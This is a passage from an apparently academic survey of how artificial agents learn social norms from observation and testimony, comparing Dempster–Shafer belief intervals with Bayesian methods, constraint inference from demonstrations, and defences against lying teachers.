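Sarathy and colleagues attach a belief interval to every norm. They treat the midpoint of the interval as the agent's estimate and the width as its lack of evidence. In their example, an agent assigns [0.9, 1] to a duty to be quiet in the library, [0.3, 0.6] to a ban on talking, and [0, 0.3] to a duty to talk. The last interval expresses some confidence that there is no duty to talk.

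Any patron, member of staff or sign can be a source. The agent records whether each source endorses, rejects or leaves open each norm, and weights the source by its reliability. A quiet patron counts as endorsing the duty to be quiet. This is questionable, because forty strangers who are quiet only because they have nothing to say to each other would count as forty endorsements.

The agent updates each norm after each source:

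new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the new source

Plausibility follows the same formula. The two weights add up to 1, and a larger p₂ gives the new source more influence. Belief and plausibility given a source are both 1 if it definitely endorses the norm and both 0 if it rejects the norm. With p₂ at 0.1, an agent that starts at [0, 1] moves to [0.1, 1] after an endorsement, then to [0.09, 0.9] after a rejection.

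Each definite answer multiplies the width by p₁, whether or not it agrees with earlier answers. The width therefore depends on how many sources the agent has heard and how heavily it weighted them. Disagreement among the sources affects only the midpoint.

*What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) uses the same kind of interval on a robot called Pepper, which asks a person about an action in its current surroundings. If the norm is new to the robot, a yes sets the norm's interval to [1, 1] and a no sets it to [0, 0], so a single answer removes all the ignorance the interval was meant to represent.

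### From survey answers to norms

The data for the learning algorithm came from two surveys, which *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes in more detail. The first is the picture study in which 95% of the norms were listed for only one scene. Its 100 participants had a minute per picture to type what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. The 95% figure covers only what people were supposed to do, based on the seven most frequent answers for each of eight scenes. For permitted actions, the share was 84%.

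In the second survey, 360 people judged 14 actions for each scene: the seven most frequent answers for that scene and seven actions from other scenes. When asked what was permitted, they accepted 97% of a scene's own actions, even though some, such as using computers in the library, had been listed by only 32% of the first group. They also accepted 66% of the actions from other scenes. Permissions are therefore less specific to a scene than they appear from the first group's lists.

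Sarathy and colleagues then gave the algorithm the answers of 30 people for each of two scenes. Its intervals narrowed with each person's answers and converged on the share of people who had said yes, even for actions such as running, which people allowed on the jogging path but not in the library.

The researchers describe this as learning from observation, but the algorithm received survey answers in which each person had said yes or no to every action. A real visitor sees most people do one or two things, and what people do can show only that they consider an action permitted. An agent that counted only what people did would end up believing that anything it had seen was allowed. The researchers also gave every participant the same weight, so they did not test how the method handles unequal reliability.

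### An agent that does not know where it is

An agent can also attribute good evidence to the wrong context. Sarathy and colleagues simulated two agents that move from the general area of a library into a boardroom and receive survey answers along the way. Agent 1 always knows which room it is in. Agent 2 is unsure near the threshold, so it counts what it observes there towards the norms of both rooms, in proportion to how likely it thinks it is to be in each.

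The table shows how many people said that an action was permitted, and the interval each agent ended up with:

| Action and context | People who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
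| Using computers in the boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |
| Drinking in the library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

Agent 2's interval for talking in the library is narrower than Agent 1's, but wrong. Everybody allows talking in the boardroom, and some of those answers raised Agent 2's estimate for the library. The reverse happened with walking, which most people allow only in the library. For all ten norms with data, Agent 1's interval contained the share of people who said yes. Agent 2's missed it six times, three of them by 0.03 or less.

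The researchers expected uncertainty about context to make an agent less certain of the norms. They also expected it to narrow the agent's intervals, because the agent would count observations near the threshold twice. The double counting had the stronger effect. For the four actions with data in both rooms, Agent 2's intervals are 0.21 to 0.23 wide, while Agent 1's are 0.36 to 0.38. Agent 2 even became more confident about using computers in the boardroom, for which it had no evidence.

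Agent 1's intervals are also all about equally wide, whether 32% or 100% of people had said yes. This follows from the update rule, although Sarathy and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to imperfect agreement among the participants. In Dempster–Shafer theory the interval should contain the true probability, but only if the evidence is sound. An agent in Agent 2's position could wait to count its observations until it was clearly inside one room, then work out where it had crossed the threshold and assign each observation to the right context.

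### Combining what people say

Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, uses Dempster–Shafer theory to learn what a population considers obligatory, optional or forbidden from what its members say. He weights each statement by the probability that the speaker is giving a sincere opinion. The hearer cannot check sincerity directly, so Olson proposes that it estimate how often it would speak its mind in the same situation. This may work for people who resemble the speaker, but a robot that has never had a boss, for example, has no experience from which to estimate how often it would speak frankly to one.

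In one example, a visitor wants to know whether an imaginary people called the Flarps have to wear shoes in public. Karli, a Flarp, says in the library that you don't have to, which, if true, means shoes are either optional or forbidden. People speak freely in that library, so the visitor considers Karli 90% reliable and assigns 0.9 to {optional, forbidden} and the remaining 0.1 to the full set {obligatory, optional, forbidden}. Demarcus, who works in a coffee shop, yells "put on shoes!" under pressure from his boss. The visitor considers him only 30% reliable and assigns 0.3 to {obligatory} and the remaining 0.7 to the full set.

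Dempster's rule combines the two by multiplying each mass from one source with each mass from the other. The product goes to the answers that both sets have in common:

| | Karli: not obligatory (0.9) | Karli: no information (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Demarcus: obligatory (0.3)** | contradiction, 0.27 | obligatory, 0.03 |
| **Demarcus: no information (0.7)** | not obligatory, 0.63 | no information, 0.07 |

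Karli and Demarcus cannot both be right, so the rule discards the 0.27 and divides the other products by the remaining 0.73. This gives 0.86 for "not obligatory", 0.04 for "obligatory" and 0.10 for the set of all three statuses. The interval for "not obligatory" is about [0.86, 0.96]. The visitor still doesn't know whether shoes are optional or forbidden, but can safely go barefoot either way.

Before an agent can act on an interval, it has to decide whether the interval counts as a belief. Olson and Forbus's 2021 system sets the threshold at a midpoint of 0.9. "Not obligatory" has a midpoint of 0.91, so it just passes. But that result depends on the visitor's guess about how sincere Demarcus is. If the visitor had considered him 40% reliable instead of 30%, the midpoint would be 0.89 and the claim would fail.

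Results can depend heavily on the threshold. Wen, Siddiqui and Williams used Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms* to learn what people mean by polite requests such as "Could I have some noodles?" They accepted 115 norms with a threshold of 0.5 but only six with a threshold of 0.81. A threshold that suits one method may not suit another. In the library test, everyone said reading was permitted, but Agent 1's interval for it was [0.63, 1.0]. The midpoint is 0.82, so with a threshold of 0.9 the agent would not accept the unanimous answer.

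Olson derives his method from five axioms about how a learner should combine statements:

- Agreement between speakers should strengthen a claim, and disagreement should weaken it.
- The order of the statements should not matter.
- It should not matter how the learner groups them.
- Considering the same statement again should change nothing.
- No speaker should completely override another.

Sarathy and colleagues' update breaks the axiom about order because it gives recent sources more weight. Dempster's rule satisfies the first three axioms but breaks the other two. Under the rule, if the visitor considered Karli 100% reliable, Demarcus would have no effect on the result. If the visitor combined Karli's remark with itself, belief in it would rise from 0.9 to 0.99.

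Olson repairs both faults. If a source leaves no mass on the full set of answers, the learner sets some aside as doubt before combining that source with others. The learner also records which statements it has used so that it doesn't count any of them twice. The repair against overriding is weak because it does nothing when a source already leaves a little doubt. If Karli were 99.9% reliable, Demarcus's shout would still count, but it would raise the belief that shoes are obligatory to only 0.0004.

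### The dispute with Bayesians

To apply Bayes' rule to the Flarps, the visitor needs a prior probability that they consider shoes obligatory. Olson argues that nobody could justify such a number, because a newcomer cannot read minds. Giving each status an equal probability would treat ignorance as knowledge. He also objects that probabilities must add up to 1, so a learner whose evidence gives "obligatory" a probability of one third must give "not obligatory" two thirds, even if nothing supports it. With belief functions, the visitor needs only the probability that each speaker is sincere.

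A Bayesian could reply that the two thirds is the probability the visitor should use for betting, given everything known so far, and not a measure of the evidence. The visitor also has to guess how sincere Karli and Demarcus are, and that guess is no easier to justify than a prior.

The conclusion depends on the visitor's prior. If an insincere speaker would have said the same thing whatever the norm was, Karli's remark is ten times as probable when shoes are not obligatory as when they are, and Demarcus's shout is 0.7 times as probable. Together they multiply the odds of "not obligatory" by 7. A visitor who starts with even odds ends up giving "not obligatory" a probability of 88%, and one who starts with a third on each status ends up at 93%. Both figures lie inside the interval from Dempster's rule. But a visitor who starts out 90% sure that shoes are obligatory ends up at 44%, far below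 that interval.

Whether that last visitor is reasonable depends on where the 90% came from. If nine of the ten societies they had visited before required shoes, the prior summarises real experience, and ignoring it would waste information. If the 90% is only habit, the visitor is better off without it. Dempster's rule can use past experience only as another source, whose reliability the visitor would also have to estimate.

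A hierarchical prior answers part of Olson's objection. The learner puts a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability instead of settling on one. Suppose a visitor is estimating the share of Flarps who consider shoes obligatory and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally probable. The visitor expects 50%, but the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 2.5% to 97.5%. If the visitor then asks 200 Flarps and half say yes, the estimate is still 50%, but the range shrinks to between 43% and 57%. A Bayesian can therefore also distinguish ignorance from an even split. The members in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of silly rules did something similar, since their starting values determined how far one meeting could shift their estimate.

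A learner can also use data from several societies to estimate how much such shares usually vary between societies. The designer still has to choose the top-level distribution. Treating every share as equally probable is also an assumption, and probably a poor one where most societies largely agree. Data from enough societies would outweigh the designer's choice, but a newcomer in its first society has only that choice to rely on.

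The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives 1% to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything on which they disagree and concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. The same could happen if one librarian was 99% sure that silence is obligatory, another was 99% sure that it is forbidden, and each left 1% for "optional".

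Olson's repair handles this case well. If the visitor sets aside a doubt of 0.1 for each librarian, the rule gives about 0.47 each to "obligatory" and "forbidden", 0.01 to "optional" and 0.05 to the set of all three. The example is also a weaker argument for Bayes' rule than it looks, because a Bayesian who started with equal priors and took the two librarians' probabilities at face value, as independent evidence, would also become certain that silence is optional. The absurd result comes from believing that each librarian had completely ruled out the other's answer.

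Neither of Sarathy and colleagues' two papers from 2017 runs a Bayesian learner on the same data, so their results show that an agent can learn belief intervals but not that the intervals work better than a Bayesian approach. An experiment could test this with the existing answers from the 360 participants. It would give both learners the first few answers, then compare how well each predicts the rest and how often its range contains the true share.

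### When sources are not independent

Dempster's rule assumes that the sources are independent. Ten people who are each as unreliable as Demarcus would together produce a belief of 0.97 that shoes are obligatory, because the chance that all ten are insincere is only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But if all ten work for the boss who scolded him, they may all be insincere for the same reason. Ten shouts would then provide little more evidence than one, so the belief should stay near 0.3.

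Olson's safeguard stops the learner from counting Karli's remark twice, but it treats a second person who repeats what Karli told them as a new source. Members often pass norms on in this way. In Savarimuthu and colleagues' park, agents could confirm a norm they had only heard about from others. In an open society, a group of newcomers may all repeat the same mistaken guess, and a learner that treated them as independent sources would soon be sure the guess was right.

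Bayesian learners make the same mistake if they multiply likelihoods as though the sources were independent. They can avoid it by including the common cause in the model, for instance the possibility that the boss ordered everyone to say the same thing. But they must first suspect such a cause, which they might do if they notice that the ten employees use the same words or speak up only when the boss is in the room.

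A further problem arises when sources contradict each other. Olson and Forbus's 2021 system gives every statement a mass of 0.9, whoever makes it. In one of their examples, a bus driver and a sign say that passengers may eat on the bus, two friends say that they should not, and a stranger, whose statement counts as much as the driver's, says that they should. The system gives both "optional" and "forbidden" the interval [0.47, 0.48], which is very narrow for five sources that disagree so much. By the arithmetic of Dempster's rule, about 99.8% of the combined mass was contradictory and was therefore discarded.

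When Dempster's rule combines many sources, it can turn a modest majority into near certainty. Suppose 60 of 100 regulars say silence is obligatory, 40 say it isn't, and the visitor considers each of them 50% reliable. The rule gives "obligatory" a belief above 0.999, while Sarathy and colleagues' averaging would give about 0.6. Dempster's rule treats the 40 as mistaken about a single fact, which makes sense if the library has a written policy that they haven't read. If the regulars simply hold different views about silence, the average describes them better.

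### Members who lie

Some sources may mislead a learner on purpose. If everyone it hears from calls hitting people obligatory, combining their statements can only make the learner more certain that it is. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tried to prevent this by giving the learner five principles that no statement can override. Four prohibit harming others, being unfair, restricting others' freedom and blocking their access to resources. The fifth makes helping obligatory.

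The learner uses a large store of general knowledge to compare each norm it hears with these principles. If told that kicking a dog is good, it infers that kicking a dog harms it and that harming is forbidden, so it rejects the claim, however many people repeat it. If no principle applies, it adopts whatever the evidence supports.

The test used 133 descriptions of offences from psychological studies of how people tell moral rules from conventions. Hitting a sibling breaks a moral rule, for example, while a boy who enters the girls' bathroom breaks a convention. Olson and Forbus reversed all the labels to create an "Inverted World" where people call hitting obligatory. They trained one learner with the principles and one without, then asked both about the 109 different cases:

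| | With principles | Without principles |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| of which based on prohibitions | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| of which based on the obligation to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Local conventions adopted | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

Prohibitions are easier to protect than obligations because they extend to particular cases. A ban on harming forbids every way of harming, but an obligation to help does not require every way of helping, since nobody has to share, donate and nurse the sick on every occasion. The learner therefore could not reject the claim that one should not help an injured person. Olson and Forbus suggest making obligations more specific, such as donating once a year, or having the learner work out what would happen if nobody helped.

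The test favoured the learner with principles in some ways. Where the original studies disagreed about whether an offence was moral or conventional, the researchers chose the label that fitted their principles. They also added concepts by hand when a principle needed them and the knowledge store lacked them. Outside the test, the learner could not recognise a kind of harm that its knowledge store did not connect with harming.

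The fixed principles can also block norms that the learner should accept. The learner rejected one of the Inverted World's conventions, talking back to a teacher, because it found a link between this and harm. A surgeon's duty to cure a patient may require cutting, which the ban on harm forbids. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because they reveal moral dilemmas, but an agent that assists the surgeon still has to decide whether to hand over the scalpel. They also accept that the principles will sometimes contradict a society's sincere moral beliefs, because they think some of those beliefs are wrong. Whoever chooses the principles decides which beliefs count as wrong, and no later evidence can correct a bad choice.

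The principles don't protect the learner from lies about conventions. It was right to adopt 74 of the Inverted World's 75 conventions because everybody there agreed, but in an ordinary society a liar could teach it false ones just as easily. The 2021 system assigns a mass of 0.9 to every statement, so three statements that an action is obligatory outweigh two that it is forbidden. The midpoint for "obligatory" comes to 0.91, which passes the threshold for belief. The system also treats each sentence as a separate source, so one liar who spoke three times could outweigh two honest members who each spoke once.

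## Learning from members who differ

A learner that watches conduct can also count one member several times. Suppose each traveller has a 0.3 probability of disliking town b enough to avoid it on every journey, and would otherwise take the shorter road through it. Without a ban, the probability that one traveller avoids b on eight journeys is still 0.3, because a single settled taste explains all eight. The probability that eight travellers with independent tastes each avoid b once is 0.3⁸, or about 0.00007. A ban that everybody obeys would make both observations certain. The eight journeys by one person therefore raise the odds of a ban by a factor of 3.3, while the eight travellers raise them by about 15,000.

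The second case is so strong because the members differ. If a trader, a pilgrim and a doctor all avoid b, one rule would explain all three, but without a rule each would need a separate reason.

### Separating norms from desires

Tan and Ong, in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people understand a norm as a constraint on everybody in the same situation, and a desire as belonging to one person. An observer can therefore learn a norm by combining observations of many people, but has to work out each person's desires separately.

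They tested this on 200 Americans with two stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, although the restaurant has a place to return it. Casey, who has been watching, can either say nothing or ask Bailey to return the tray. Bailey is the "actor", who can comply with a possible norm, and Casey is the "judge", who can enforce it. In the other, Avery drops some crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches.

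Some participants estimated the probabilities that the models needed, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there were a norm. Others judged from the characters' actions how likely it was that the norm existed and what each character wanted. The table shows how closely five models' predictions correlated with these judgements:

| Model | Assumption | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|---|
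| Fully connected | A norm changes what people want, and also affects their actions directly | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | A norm affects actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | A norm affects actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | Norms play no part | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | Desires play no part | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model, although its average correlation is only slightly higher than that of the joint-effect model (0.939 against 0.931). Participants' direct estimates are better evidence for it. Participants thought that a norm would make people more likely to want to return their trays, and also more likely to return them regardless of what they wanted.

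The model without norms did as well as the full one on the tray story, so that story alone doesn't show that people need the idea of a norm to make these judgements. The littering story is more convincing. Tan and Ong suggest this is because a prohibition tends to conflict with what people want, which makes its effect easier to separate from the effect of their desires.

Many participants were already sure that both norms existed, so the experiment could hardly show them discovering one. Each story also had only one actor and one judge, so the experiment has not shown that people draw a stronger conclusion from eight different travellers than from eight journeys by the same traveller.

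### A learner that assumes shared norms

Oldenburg and Tan, in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built artificial agents on the same idea. They start from a Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act at once, their actions change the surroundings, and each collects rewards of its own. To make it a "norm-augmented" Markov game, they give every agent beliefs about which norms the whole group follows nearly all the time. A norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 if it has not. The agent then deducts the expected cost of violations from its reward:

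adjusted reward = own reward − sum over all norms of (probability of the norm × cost of violating it × 1 if violated, 0 if not)

For example, if an agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to a ban on picking a certain apple, and a penalty of 1 point to violating it, the agent would deduct 0.4 points for picking the apple.

In the simulation, agents eat apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back faster where more of them are left, and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Each agent has a marked territory and an appearance that shows whether it is a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian". The learner considers 68 possible norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations) and gives each a starting probability of 0.05. One prohibition forbids taking an apple with fewer than three others around it. One obligation requires cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty.

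The learner updates its belief in each norm as follows:

1. It plans on the member's behalf, as if this norm were the only one in force. This gives a value to every action that the member could take.
2. It assumes that the member chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^value, much as Scobee and Sastry do for routes.
3. It multiplies its belief in the norm by the probability of the action that the member took, then rescales the result as in Bayes' rule.

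Suppose a member can step onto either of two squares that are equally good, unless a norm forbids the left one with a penalty of 1 point. The member goes right half of the time without the norm and 73% of the time with it. Each step to the right therefore multiplies the learner's odds that the norm exists by 1.46, and each step to the left multiplies them by 0.54. It takes sixteen steps to the right in a row to raise the norm's probability from 0.05 to 0.95, the level at which the learner begins to obey it.

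This calculation treats sixteen steps by one member the same as one step each by sixteen members. The learner assumes that it knows what every member wants, so it never considers that one of them may simply dislike the left. It also assumes that every member is certain of the norms. This means it doesn't have to infer each member's beliefs, but the assumption is often false in an open society.

An agent acts on its beliefs by planning in two modes. Normally it collects apples while avoiding whatever it believes the norms prohibit. When the condition for an obligation arises, such as a dirty river, it stops collecting and looks for the most efficient way to fulfil the obligation. If several obligations arise, it deals with them in order. In some experiments, the agent follows every norm to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.95. In others, it picks a set of norms at random according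 to their probabilities, follows them for 10 or 15 steps, and picks again. This lets it try out norms it is unsure of.

### Newcomers, generations and new societies

Oldenburg and Tan first placed one newcomer among three experienced agents, one in each role, that followed two prohibitions and three obligations. They ran this and each later experiment 13 times. On average, after 300 steps, the newcomer had recognised 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or about four out of thirteen. That share had been 47% after 75 steps, so watching longer helped the newcomer find more real norms but also led it to accept more false ones.

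The newcomer inferred some false norms from situations that never arose. The cleaner never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move around at such times and concluded that doing so was forbidden. Other false norms overlapped with real ones. A cleaner who has to clean at 30% dirt will also clean at 40%, so the newcomer accepted both rules. These overlapping errors do little harm, so the low precision overstates how poorly the newcomer learned.

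The newcomer also failed to learn that farmers had to pay their cleaner, and its final belief in this duty averaged only 0.4. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often did not manage it, which the newcomer took as evidence that there was no such duty.

Oldenburg and Tan contrast the 300 steps with the millions that trial-and-error learners need. The comparison favours their agent, which had a model of its surroundings, knew the members' goals and chose from a list that contained the right answers. The agent also does more computation at each step.

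A second experiment tested whether norms outlast the members who hold them. It began with six agents, two in each role, and three of the six knew the norms. The agents died at staggered times, and each death brought in a newcomer that gave every norm a probability of 0.05. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations faded, and even lives of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them.

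All the agents demonstrated the prohibition, but a new cleaner could learn a cleaner's duty only from the one other cleaner. The agents in this experiment also picked a new set of norms every 10 steps, so they often left the river half clean and gave the next generation even less to learn from.

In a third experiment, three newcomers, one in each role, started without any experienced members. They tried out norms at random and took each other's attempts as evidence. For the norms that eventually spread, the agents' average belief rose gradually, and then the geometric mean of their beliefs rose sharply. The geometric mean stays low until all the agents agree. If three agents give a norm probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.66 but the geometric mean is 0.21. The published curves cover only norms that ended with high belief, so they had to rise, but they do show that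 the agents came to agree on some norms.

Many of these norms were useless. One, "do not move when you are facing east", seems to have emerged in about six of the 13 runs. Oldenburg and Tan blame the built-in penalty for violations, which made agents obey any norm they believed in, whether or not it helped them.

They present this as convergence among agents who may begin with different beliefs. But all three agents seem to have started with the same low belief in every norm and diverged only through what they tried and saw. A harder test would mix members who are sure of one norm with members who are equally sure of a conflicting one.

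### One constraint behind several tasks

Members with different goals also go to different places, which helps keep a learner from forbidding a route just because it has not seen anyone use it. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) therefore infer one constraint from experts who perform several tasks. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

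Their program alternates between two steps. It finds the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows for each task. It then searches for a new constraint that penalises this behaviour as much as possible while the experts still comply across all tasks. A constraint that closes a corridor may fit the experts' behaviour on nine tasks, but the program will reject it if the experts on the tenth use that corridor.

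The researchers tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could pass through but was not supposed to. From the demonstrations for one task, the program inferred nonexistent walls that would have made more than half of the ten tasks impossible. With data from all ten tasks, it recovered the maze approximately. Learning ten separate constraints and then combining them, either by averaging them or by taking the strictest, did not work, probably because each one forbade most of what lay off its own route. A newcomer should likewise pool its observations before it draws conclusions.

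Kim and colleagues show that to identify a constraint exactly, a learner would need to observe as many distinct optimal experts as there are combinations of state and action, so a grid with 100 squares and four moves would require 400. Each expert must also give up some reward because of the constraint. The researchers consider this too demanding and prove a weaker result for learners whose future tasks resemble the ones they have observed. The number of tasks such a learner has to see grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible constraints, although halving the permitted error quadruples that number. The guarantee doesn't cover newcomers whose tasks are unlike any they have seen members do.

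Chou, Berenson and Ozay had already used several tasks in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018). Their method generates routes more efficient than the demonstrated ones, assumes they are unsafe, and looks for a forbidden region consistent with all the tasks. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopted Kim and colleagues' approach.

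These methods require knowing each demonstrator's goal. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop part of this requirement by inferring private preferences and shared constraints together. In their test, the program received a shuffled, unlabelled set of routes across a grid, ten from travellers who liked grass and ten from travellers who liked rocks. Neither type could enter water. The program estimates how likely each route is to have come from each type, then uses these estimates to infer each type's preferences. Next, it looks for the unvisited squares that, if forbidden, would best explain all the routes. It repeats this cycle ten times.

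The program found the water, but it also marked some dry squares that neither type had a reason to visit. Its error in recovering the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. However, most of this advantage probably does not come from recognising that the travellers differed. In a separate test, Shah and colleagues made the program treat all travellers as a single type. The error was also 0.027, and allowing two types reduced it only to 0.023.

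Sometimes a learner needs information about one particular member. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) describes a robot that infers the constraints on a partner's movements so that the two can work together. In one setting, its error fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. Watching the same partner repeatedly suits this purpose, but what the robot learns may not hold for anyone else.

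### When members share a taste

The factor of 15,000 depends on the eight travellers having independent tastes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something, such as the smell of the tannery, puts everybody off b. The probability that all eight avoid b without a ban is then at least 0.1, so their conduct can raise the odds of a ban by at most a factor of 10. Another eighty travellers would add almost no evidence, because the smell would explain their behaviour equally well.

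The learner has to find members who differ in the respect that might explain the conduct. A ban becomes more likely if a traveller who has lost his sense of smell also takes the long way round, or if a leather merchant refuses to enter b even though her best supplier is there. One such member can provide more evidence than many ordinary travellers.

### Norms that depend on role

A learner that ignores roles will make mistakes, like the agent in Malle and colleagues' classroom, and may even conclude from a teacher's interruptions that pupils are allowed to interrupt too. Oldenburg and Tan avoid this by making the role part of the norm. Their list has separate versions of the duty to clean the river for cleaners, farmers and egalitarians, and the learner collects evidence for each. This works because an agent's appearance shows its role. Without such a cue, a visitor to a library may have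 to infer from somebody's behaviour that they work there, and then use the same behaviour to learn what staff may do.

A role can also depend on the situation instead of the person. Mukherjee and colleagues model drivers who meet at a junction, where each driver sometimes has the other car on the left and sometimes on the right. Their agents cannot tell one another apart, so each learns one policy for each position and uses it with every other agent. The learner can safely pool observations of different drivers, but must keep observations from the two positions separate.

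Dividing the evidence by role leaves less of it for each norm, which is partly why the cleaners' duty died out in the second experiment. As a compromise, a learner could start with its estimate for the whole society and gradually adjust it for each role as it observes members in that role. Suppose 2% of people in a library walk behind the desk, and the visitor gives this figure the weight of ten observations. If the visitor then sees librarians walk behind the desk on five out of five occasions, the estimate for librarians rises to 35%, and after twenty such occasions it is 67%. The visitor learns that the rule for readers does not apply to staff, but only after repeated observations.

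### Subgroups with norms of their own

Suppose half of the travellers come from a community that forbids entering town b, and the other half from one that forbids entering town c. A learner that treats them as one group will see many people in both towns. It will conclude either that neither town is forbidden, or that both are but half of the travellers disobey. Both conclusions are wrong for both communities. Imitation learning has a similar problem. According to *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (2021), a model that can represent only one way of doing a task has to average the different ways in its data. If half of the demonstrators walk to the left of a pillar and half to the right, the average path runs into the pillar.

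People who live apart can still share norms. Mukherjee and colleagues placed 225 agents on a grid, where they learned which side of the road to drive on. Agents with four or fewer neighbours agreed faster than agents with many, because they met the same partners more often. The researchers had thought that rival local norms might form and delay agreement if agents met only their nearest neighbours. They still accept that different norms can coexist in populations that are isolated enough. A newcomer therefore has more reason to suspect separate norms where two groups rarely interact.

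Researchers have long known how to sort unlabelled demonstrations into groups. *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors* (2019) mentions an earlier algorithm that clusters routes and infers an intention for each cluster. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method, developed by Qiao and colleagues in 2023, that infers a separate constraint for each group. The method learns which situations and actions are typical of each group of demonstrators, assigns every route to the group that most probably produced it, and infers a constraint from each group's routes. It repeats these steps until its learned behaviour reproduces the demonstrations.

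Shah and colleagues made the opposite assumption, that their travellers had different preferences but the same constraints. A newcomer cannot know in advance which assumption fits. People who avoid b may do so because of their own norm or their own taste, and a method that groups people by where they go will put them together either way. Shah and colleagues' program also needs the number of types as an input. It merges different people if that number is too low and splits similar people if it is too high. In the extreme case, a learner could give every member a private norm that explained their conduct perfectly, but a newcomer would learn nothing about the society from those norms.

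Repeated observations of the same people can help to distinguish a subgroup's norm from ordinary disobedience. Suppose ten travellers each make three journeys, and nine of the 30 journeys go through b. There are two possible explanations:

- All ten travellers are subject to a ban, and each of them breaks it on 30% of journeys.
- Each traveller has a 30% chance of coming from a community without a ban. Those who do always go through b, and the others never do.

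If three of the ten travellers went through b on all nine of their journeys, the second explanation makes this pattern about 200,000 times as probable as the first. But if the observer had seen each traveller only once, and three had gone through b, both explanations would make that result equally probable. To tell such explanations apart, a learner needs to record who did each thing as well as what they did.

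Even so, the three might be habitual offenders. How people respond to them can help settle this. If the other seven scold one another for entering b but ignore these three, the seven probably think the ban does not apply to the three. If they scold the three as well, and the three apologise or try to enter unseen, all ten probably recognise the same ban. If the three instead reply that the ban does not apply to them, the two groups disagree about whom it binds, and the newcomer has to learn both positions.

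A newcomer that knows both positions still has to decide which one to follow. Alcaraz designed an agent that takes its norms from several stakeholders who may disagree. It keeps their arguments explicit and uses a separate reasoning component to decide whether a norm applies in a given context. A newcomer designed this way could explain to either group why it broke that group's rule, which is an advantage over averaging.

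### Norms that members privately reject

Members may also appear to support a norm that they privately reject, like the women in Bicchieri's example of the veil. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members privately reject a norm but mistakenly believe that most others support it.

The experiment by Tan and Ong shows how such a mistake could begin. When a character complied with a norm or enforced it, participants thought it more likely that the character wanted what the norm required. This inference is reasonable when people are free to do as they like. In the community with the veil, however, each woman who made it would become more convinced that the others approved of veiling, and her own veil would mislead them in the same way. The experiment did not include a group that privately rejected its norm, so it supports only the first step, that people infer desires from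 compliance and enforcement.

The three newcomers in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation are a similar case. They came to obey rules that benefited none of them, such as the one about facing east, because each took the others' compliance as a sign that the rules were in force. The parallel is only partial, because these agents had no opinions about the rules to hide from one another.

A newcomer that watches only public conduct will get the veil norm right, but one that relies on what the women say in private may conclude that the veil is optional. A newcomer should therefore ask each member what she thinks of someone who goes without a veil and what she believes the others would think. If most members say that they would not mind but the others would, the newcomer has found both the norm and the mistaken belief that keeps it in place.

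## Keeping up with norms that change

A newcomer that has asked every member the right questions knows the norms as they stood when it asked. If the members later give up the veil, the newcomer has to notice the change. A learner that never discounts old evidence may notice so late that it does no better than an agent with a hard-coded list of norms.

Suppose a visitor to the library has heard 300 telephone calls and nobody has objected to any of them. With the invented probabilities from before (0.2 for a frown at a violation and 0.01 for a stray frown), these calls divide the odds of a ban by about 10²⁸. Then the library bans telephones, and about one call in five draws a frown. Each call now multiplies the odds by about 1.5 on average, so the visitor has to hear almost 150 more calls to return to its starting odds. This may take a long time, because most members stop making calls once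 they know about the ban.

The problem is the visitor's choice of hypotheses, not Bayes' rule. The visitor compared only two, that the ban had always existed and that it had never existed, and both are false.

### Discounting and sliding windows

The simplest remedy is discounting, which reduces the weight of old evidence a little with every new observation:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × new observation

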